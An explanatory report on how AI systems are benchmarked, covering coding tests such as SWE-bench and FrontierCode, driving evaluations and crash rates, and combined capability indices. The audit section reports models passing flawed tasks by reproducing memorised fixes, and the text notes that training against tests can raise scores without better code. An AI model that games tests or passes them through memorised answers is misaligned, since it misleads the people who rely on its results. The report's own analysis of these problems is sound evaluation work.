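The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose 3 of 10 samples are correct. For one attempt, the result is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For five attempts, 21 of the 252 ways to choose five samples from ten contain only wrong answers, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. A simpler formula, $1-(1-0.3)^5$, gives 83% for five attempts, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

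OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts, while GPT-3 solved none. The higher figure assumes that someone can pick out a correct answer among the 100. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when unit tests picked the answer and 44.5% when the answer was the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. A user without tests therefore gets much less from repeated attempts than the 100-attempt scores imply.

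### Fixing real software

HumanEval problems need only a few lines of code, whereas programmers at work usually change large programs that other people wrote. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on changes of that kind. Its 2,294 tasks were selected from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, to 12 popular Python projects. Each selected pull request had been accepted by the project, fixed a reported issue, and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch, a file listing the lines to change, without seeing the tests.

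One SWE-bench task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates software documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that the researchers had trained for the benchmark, found the right function among 1,558 lines of input and edited it. But its patch made the function behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human developer's fix checked the setting first. The patch failed because one of the hidden tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares the text with the expected output. SWE-bench tasks include a median of 51 further tests to catch damage to features that already worked.

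When SWE-bench launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Part of the difficulty came from the set-up. The models could not search the code themselves, so a search program chose which files to show them. At one common setting, it found none of the relevant files in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 solved 4.8% when given the files that the human developer had edited. Later systems had agent harnesses that let a model search the code, run it and revise the patch, so the rise in scores since 2023 reflects better harnesses as well as better models.

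Some tasks were also unfair because their tests checked for things the issue did not mention. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a cleaner subset of 500 tasks, which OpenAI selected from 1,699 after three software engineers had reviewed each one. SWE-bench Verified became the version that AI companies reported when they released a model.

### What the audits found

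By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

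| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details the issue doesn't specify | 35.5% | A test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
| Tests check for extra features | 18.8% | The original change fixed three issues, but the task describes one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the practical maximum.

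Some models passed flawed tasks anyway, and memorization is one likely reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added a parameter of that name in a later version. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, all three reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini produced the corrected line of code when given only a task's ID number.

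OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. But Stanford HAI still charted the benchmark in April 2026, and Epoch AI lists results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had longer tasks and showed fewer signs of memorised answers. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Even if the leading model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. Faulty tests can raise a score as well as lower it, because some are so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this as the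 main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

### Long work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench, from Stanford University and the non-profit Laude Institute, covers a wider range of computer work. The model types commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. It may have to repair a server, train a small AI model or analyse data. Each task runs in its own container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and tests check the result. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, tasks include producing databases, mathematical proofs, designs for machine parts and musical scores.

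Terminal-Bench's first release, in May 2025, had 80 tasks. Version 2.0 followed in November with 89 tasks, chosen to keep leading models below 50%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 83.4% on version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in September 2026. Scores here also depend on the harness. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness and 78.2% in a more neutral one.

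Version 3.0 made the benchmark difficult again. When it launched, the best model scored 34.4%. It also made gaps between models easier to see. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0.

Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* gives these leaders in late 2026:

| Model | Score | Successful attempts out of 198 |
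|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 133 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 65.2% | 129 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 64.1% | 127 |

The last column is based on the three attempts each model gets at every task. Only six successful attempts separate first place from third, so the order could easily change in another run.

The increase from 34.4% to 67.2% exaggerates the progress between the two versions. The Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks and gave models up to eight hours for each one, which tends to raise scores. It also removed eight tasks. It removed two of these because every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts, and removing such tasks lowers scores. The two results also come from different harnesses.

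### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore a project's conventions or cause trouble later. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to accept, or "merge". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to judge patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 95 tasks from three projects and 296 patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

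METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other, or apply different standards at different times. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

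Many of the rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, but some patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. That difference is much less certain, because it shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the comparison includes only record-setting models.

The study probably understates what the models could do with help. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A check of such patches on 27 tasks found only one where a valid patch had failed, but OpenAI's audit suggests that this happens more often. Neither problem explains why maintainers rejected so many patches that had passed.

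Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to assess whether a project's maintainers would merge a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and lesser points of quality. Unit tests check whether the code works. Another check runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the problem. An AI judge assesses qualities such as readability.

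One task is to write a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the attempt scored zero, although it would have passed ordinary unit tests. Another maintainer might have accepted the patch and asked for a small correction, so the scores depend partly on what each maintainer considers a blocker.

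FrontierCode 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026 with 132 private tasks. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%, ahead of three models tied at 42%, including GPT-6 Astra. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking check or if the model looked up the solution. Other attempts earn partial or full credit depending on the non-blocking criteria, so Opus 5.5 must have passed every blocking check in at least 46% of its attempts.

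In June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks of the first version and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The two versions use different tasks, so the newer model's 46% does not show a decline from 51.8%.

### Why coding scores rise so fast

Several coding tests went from difficult to nearly exhausted in about a year or less. The first row starts from METR's figure for the best models of early 2025:

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between |
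|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 40–52% | 80.9% | About a year |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 23.3% | 80.3% | Eight months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | Under 50% | 87.4% | Ten months |

Automatic checking is probably a large part of the explanation. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of programming tasks, run the tests on every attempt, and train the model to do more of what passed, without paying a person to grade the work. Suitable tasks are also plentiful. Jimenez and colleagues released their benchmark with 19,000 training tasks from 37 other projects, and anyone can collect more from GitHub in the same way. A developer who wants to train a model to write good music or give sound legal advice has no comparably cheap and reliable check.

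Training of this kind improves whatever the tests measure. If the tests don't measure readability or adherence to a project's conventions, a model can become much better at passing them without becoming equally good at writing code that maintainers want, which fits METR's results. FrontierCode's tasks are private, so developers can't train on the exact questions. But its AI judge makes code quality easier to grade, and developers could train models against similar judges, so scores for acceptable code may soon rise quickly too.

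## Driving

Testing a driving system on real roads takes cars and time and carries some risk, so researchers do most of their testing on recorded drives or in simulators. They usually divide driving into three parts: seeing what is around the car, predicting how other road users will move, and planning the car's own path.

### Seeing and predicting

KITTI, which researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago released in 2012, was an early standard test of how well a system sees the road. The system draws a three-dimensional box around each car, pedestrian and cyclist, using camera images and distance measurements from lidar, a laser scanner. As in COCO, the main metric is average precision. A box around a car counts only if its overlap with the correct box is at least 70%.

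nuScenes followed in 2019 with 1,000 scenes, which last about 20 seconds each according to *CLEAR* (2026). It drops the overlap rule, because a slightly misplaced box around a pedestrian may not touch the correct one at all. Instead, a box counts if its centre is close enough to the real one, with thresholds from half a metre to four metres. Average precision makes up half of the final score, and the other half reflects errors in position, size, direction, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. The lidar baseline in the original nuScenes paper scored about 45%, and the best entries had passed 75% by 2023. The Waymo Open Dataset, also from 2019, has a version of average precision that gives less credit to a box facing the wrong way.

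A system can locate a car perfectly and still misjudge where it will go. Two simple metrics for prediction are the average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and real positions, and the final displacement error, the distance at the end of the forecast. In the Waymo Open Dataset's forecasting task, a system gets about one second of traffic and predicts the next eight. It may submit up to six paths for each road user, since a driver approaching a junction could turn or go straight. The displacement errors count only the best of the six, so a low error doesn't show that the system identified which path was likely. Waymo's main metric, another form of average precision, also depends on how much confidence the system gave each path. The winning score in the company's yearly contest rose from about 33% in 2021 to about 45% in 2022.

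### Copying a recorded drive

An open-loop test compares a planner's path with the one a human driver took in the same situation. On nuScenes, the planner outputs the car's positions for the next three seconds. The main metric, L2 error, is the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions. A second metric, the collision rate, is how often the car would hit another road user if it followed the plan and everyone else moved as recorded. The car never actually follows the plan, so a mistake doesn't affect what happens next.

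L2 errors fell quickly, from 2.11 metres for a 2022 planner called ST-P3 to 0.37 metres for VAD in 2023. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, then built a small planner with no cameras or lidar. Its entire input is 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It had the lowest error of all:

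| Planner | Sees the road | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | Yes | 2.11 m | 0.71% |
| UniAD | Yes | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| Zhai and colleagues | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

VAD still had fewer collisions, but only by two or three in 4,819 samples. The command also contains part of the answer because the researchers, following common practice, derived it from where the human driver went over the next three seconds. Adding it cut their planner's error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

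Part of the explanation is that most of the driving is easy. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows a car going straight. A rule that simply continued straight at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, less than UniAD's 1.03. Giving UniAD's planner data on the car's own motion reduced its error to 0.46 metres, so some of the apparent progress between planners may have come from access to this data. Blanking VAD's camera images hardly changed its plans, but setting its speed reading to 100 metres per second made them wildly unrealistic.

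Li and colleagues also counted how often a plan crossed the edge of the road, which the usual metrics ignore. Plans from the straight-ahead rule did so 8.6% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a network without cameras and 1.6% for UniAD with motion data. Cameras therefore did help on a metric that depended on seeing the road. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests on similar grounds, arguing that they are fast and that their problems come from the easy scenes and the metrics. Even with better scenes and metrics, however, an open-loop test would not show how errors build up.

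### Driving in a simulator

In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the plan, and what it encounters next depends on where it ends up. Suppose a planner drifts 20 centimetres to the right every second and never corrects. In a three-second open-loop test, every plan starts from the human driver's position, so the error never exceeds 60 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the drift accumulates, and the car is three metres off course after 15 seconds.

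The best-known closed-loop tests use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. On its public leaderboard, the driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* sets the factors at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of a route and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.7 = 63. A second red light reduces the score to 44.

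Because the penalties multiply, teams could gain by stopping before the end of the route, as CARLA explains on the leaderboard's website. In March 2025, version 2.1 replaced the multiplied factors with

$$\text{driving score} = \frac{\text{route completion}}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight, now 0.40 for a red light according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*. The car in the example above now scores 90/1.4 = 64.3. The change matters more for a car that makes many mistakes, such as one that runs a red light in every fifth of the route:

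| Route completed | Red lights run | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| 40% | 2 | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| 60% | 3 | 20.6 | 27.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 19.2 | 30.8 |
| 100% | 5 | 16.8 | 33.3 |

This car scores highest under the old formula if it stops after 60% of the route, while under the new one it always raises its score by continuing. The CARLA team advises against comparing scores from before and after the change. Under both formulas, hitting a pedestrian halves the score, so a car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives flawlessly but stops halfway.

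Bench2Drive, a 2024 benchmark that also uses CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. A route counts as a success only if it gets a perfect driving score, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024). UniAD and VAD, which had done so well in open-loop tests, succeeded on 16.36% and 15.00% of routes, *nuCarla* (2025) reports. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 planners, the best of which reached a success rate of 71.4%.

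That is rapid progress, but the drives were very short and took place in towns used in the planners' training. *CLEAR* describes a harder CARLA test, longest6 v2, with routes of one to two kilometres that each contain between 5 and 21 dangerous situations. Failures compound over a route, so a planner that handled each situation correctly 70% of the time would get through 21 in a row in fewer than one in a thousand attempts.

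### Testing new plans on real recordings

Closed-loop tests take hours per model, and simulated streets differ from real ones. *NAVSIM* (2024) is a compromise. It takes a recording of real traffic and simulates what would happen if the car followed the planner's path for four seconds. The other road users replay their recorded movements, so they can't brake or swerve in response. The score does not depend on how closely the path matches the human driver's:

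$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Failing either check can reduce the score to zero. The other terms are progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC, which penalises near-misses) and comfort (C). A safe, comfortable plan scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 92%, if it makes 80% of the possible progress.

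UniAD scores 83.4% on this test, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6% for a newer planner, which leaves little room for improvement. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that NAVSIM does not measure longer drives, since the planner makes only one plan per scene. A second version of the benchmark partly addresses this by testing the planner again, after its first plan, on computer-generated views in which the car is slightly shifted or turned. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the views closest to where the first plan ended count most, and the scores from the two stages are multiplied together.

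Wang and colleagues checked whether these open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving. Across seven planners, L2 error had no significant correlation with the driving score on Bench2Drive's routes. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-lowest driving score. Scores on NAVSIM's first version were far better predictors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. But eight planners is a small sample, and newer planners tend to be better at both tests, which raises the correlation even if the tests measure somewhat different skills.

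The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision record on NAVSIM and ranked third there but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their data, because they used a version of Bench2Drive's rules that measures slow driving separately. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 under that version and 65.9 when slow driving counts against it.

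### Disengagement reports

Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report each disengagement, when a safety driver takes over from the software. In reports released in 2020, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020).

These figures don't show whose cars were safer. Companies test on different roads, and drivers may take over as a precaution when nothing has gone wrong. A company could improve its average by choosing easier routes or telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also exclude cars operating under deployment permits, so the data leave out the most mature services.

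Even one company's trend is difficult to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the reports to criticise a planned robotaxi service from Uber and Nuro, whose average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Either worse software or harder test routes could explain the fall.

California has now abandoned the measure because it gave no meaningful insight into safety, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under rules adopted in April 2026, companies will instead report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles driven (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

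### Crashes per million miles

Crash rates measure safety more directly, but driverless fleets and human drivers report crashes differently. People don't report about half of all crashes, while until 2025 companies had to report even a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot. For *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

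The study could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks down the 68% difference by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

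Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The rates count vehicles in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

IIHS found an 81% difference in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The agreement is encouraging, although both analyses rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. In 2025, Waymo's researchers also published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

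The human baseline depends on how crashes are counted and where they happen. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the difference 74%. The human injury rate varies even more by location; it is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a driverless fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the first figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

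The baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows that Waymo's cars crash less than the people who drive in those cities, but not how they would compare with a sober, attentive driver. It excludes motorways, and none of the cities has much snow.

### Why rare failures take so many miles to measure

A planner can score near 100% on a benchmark and still be far less reliable than a car needs to be. The planner that scored 94.6% on NAVSIM avoids at-fault collisions in about 99.1% of scenes. Each scene lasts four seconds, so failing at that rate in ordinary driving would mean a collision roughly every seven minutes. The real rate would be lower because NAVSIM's scenes are harder than ordinary driving, but a test of this kind cannot measure the reliability that matters on the road. A planner that crashes once in 1,000 scenes could easily tie on a 1,000-scene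 test with one that crashes a tenth as often. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates that Tesla's driving software improves by about 0.6 doublings a year. At that pace, a tenfold improvement in reliability would take more than five years.

The worst crashes are also rare in road records, so chance has a large effect on their measured rate. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the human rate predicts. If the human rate is exact, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo is clearly ahead of the human baseline, but its serious-crash rate is about 14 times as high at the low end of that range as at the high end.

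Deaths are rarer still. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Each fatal crash would raise the number of miles required. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference. Its totals also combine many versions of its software and hardware, and splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. By the time a fleet has driven enough miles to measure its rarest failures, many of those miles may come from software it no longer uses.

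## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 rarely have scores on the same tests. Most benchmarks therefore don't last long enough to provide a unit like crashes per million miles, which means the same thing in 2021 and 2026.

A plain average can mislead when models have taken different tests. Suppose an older model scores 90% on test A and 80% on test B, while a newer one scores 85% on B and 45% on a harder test, C. Their averages are 85% and 65%, although the newer model did better on the only test they both took. Swapping one test for another can also change a model's average when the model has not changed.

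### Weighted averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, has nine tests in four groups, and each group counts for 25%:

| Group | Test | Weight | Questions | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | Private | 1812 (Elo) |
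| | AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business apps) | 5% | Private | 78% |
| | GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 5% | Public | 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Private | 46% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Public | 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | Public | 63% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics problems) | 10% | Private | 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual recall) | 15% | Mostly private | 48 (net score) |
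| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Public | 68% |

Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the weight, a majority for the first time. The company wants to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the index.

Some results need converting before they can be averaged. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The leading rating of 1812 becomes 66%, and a rating of 1000 becomes 25%. AA-Omniscience contributes two numbers. The share of correct answers has a weight of 10%, and a measure of how well the model avoids making up answers has a weight of 5%.

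The weights are a judgement about what matters, and they can decide which model ranks first when scores are close. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 scored four percentage points higher than Astra on FrontierCode and four lower on Terminal-Bench-Science, and these differences cancel because the tests have equal weight. If ten percentage points of weight moved from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5.5 would gain 1.3 points and Astra 2.1, which would remove most of the lead. Six models led at least one of the nine tests, so other weights could favour other models.

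### Why scores from different versions don't join up

Claude Fable 5.1 led the index with 66 points on 1 September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). When version 5 of the index came out eight weeks later, the third-place model had 55 points and Fable 5.1 was not in the top three, so its score had fallen by at least 11 points. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 in November. A chart joining the September and November scores would show a small decline, although the newer model was probably ten or more points ahead on the same tests.

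Artificial Analysis changes the index often because it removes tests that leading models have mastered. It added all nine tests in their current form in September or October 2026. It made some changes in early September, sooner than planned, because the best models were improving so quickly.

Changes like this lower scores. For example, the hard subset of CritPt leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. A model that gets 72% on the remaining 40 problems and solves all 30 omitted ones would score 84% on the full set.

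Adding a constant to the version 5 scores would not make them comparable with the version 4.3 scores. GPT-6.1 Sol's results at low and maximum reasoning effort were 10 points apart on version 4.3 and 20 points apart on version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap grew from 20 points to 29. Because the first gap doubled and the second grew by less than half, no single shift or rescaling converts the old scores into the new ones.

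Comparisons between groups of models also change. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer releases or plans to release) was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 behind on version 5. The greater difficulty of the new tests is a more likely explanation than the removal of public questions that may have helped open-weight models, since the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public.

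Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. It describes the Progress Index as a single, consistent scale for comparing models released years apart. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots each model at its release date, with the score from its best effort setting. The Intelligence Index is still the better guide to current models' performance on current tests, but it is no longer suited to charting progress over many years. The website Globaia used it to chart the AI race from 2023 onward, but switched to an Epoch AI index in November 2026 because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models.

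### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Both the Progress Index and Epoch AI's index use item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing, where students often sit different exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the difference between a student's ability and a question's difficulty determines the chance of a correct answer. A student who scores 60% on a hard exam is therefore rated as more able than one who scores 60% on an easy exam.

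Item response theory makes almost no difference when every model answers the same questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared Rasch abilities with average scores on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*. The two measures had a correlation of 0.99 and ranked the models identically. The theory becomes useful when models answer different questions.

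Item response theory also lets a tester choose questions to suit each model. A question that a model is almost certain to get right or wrong reveals little about its ability, while one it has an even chance of getting right reveals the most. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted item response models to data from eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way were enough, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%.

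The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(a(C-D)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is its slope. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.2, two tests of different difficulty give these results:

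| Capability | Test with difficulty 150 | Test with difficulty 170 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 155 | 73% | 5% |
| 160 | 88% | 12% |
| 165 | 95% | 27% |
| 170 | 98% | 50% |

Capability rises steadily, by five points in each row. But on the first test, the score rises by 23 points, then 15, 7 and 3, so a chart of that test alone would make progress seem to slow almost to a halt. On the second test, the same models would seem to be speeding up.

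The slope describes how wide a range of models a test can separate. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and the ARC-AGI puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI scores therefore rise faster for the same gain in capability, and models approach the maximum score sooner.

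### Linking models that never took the same test

Two models can be compared "even if they were never evaluated on the same benchmarks", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. The comparison relies on other models that were evaluated on both models' benchmarks.

Suppose a 2023 model scores 50% on an easy test and a 2024 model scores 88%. On a hard test, the 2024 model scores 12% and a 2026 model scores 73%. If both tests have a slope of 0.2, the formula implies that the 2024 model is 10 points above the 2023 model. It also implies that the 2024 model is 10 points below the hard test's difficulty and the 2026 model is 5 points above it, a gap of 15. The 2026 model is therefore 25 points above the 2023 model.

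Errors in the linking scores carry over into the result. If the 2024 model's training data had included some of the hard test's questions and it had scored 20% instead of 12%, the calculated gap between the oldest and newest models would fall from 25 points to 22. Epoch AI's statistical model estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from many overlapping results, so one wrong score has less influence. An error that affects most models in the same direction would not average out.

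The formula does not fix the numbers on the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as with Elo ratings, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets two scores by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other scores have meaning only relative to these. A model at 160, for example, is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

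It is harder to establish whether equal distances on the scale represent equal improvements. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That property comes from the choice of curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts by assuming that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability unless a test is too easy or too hard. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not represent the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A curve that stretched the top of the scale could keep every model in the same order while making recent progress look faster. The order of the models is therefore better supported than any claim about acceleration,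 which also depends on the linear scale being right.

### Which results count

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few results. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, some from other organisations' leaderboards and some from the companies that built the models.

Before fitting the model, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0. If a known share of a test's questions are faulty, Epoch AI also lowers the raw score that counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had faults in 43% of the questions in its first three tiers. A perfect system could score only 57% if every faulty question counted against it, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. This correction would overstate the score of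 a model that got credit on some of the faulty questions.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses a model's highest score across effort settings and providers. A model's ECI can therefore combine results from settings that nobody would use together. The score reflects the upper end of what the model can do and doesn't account for cost.

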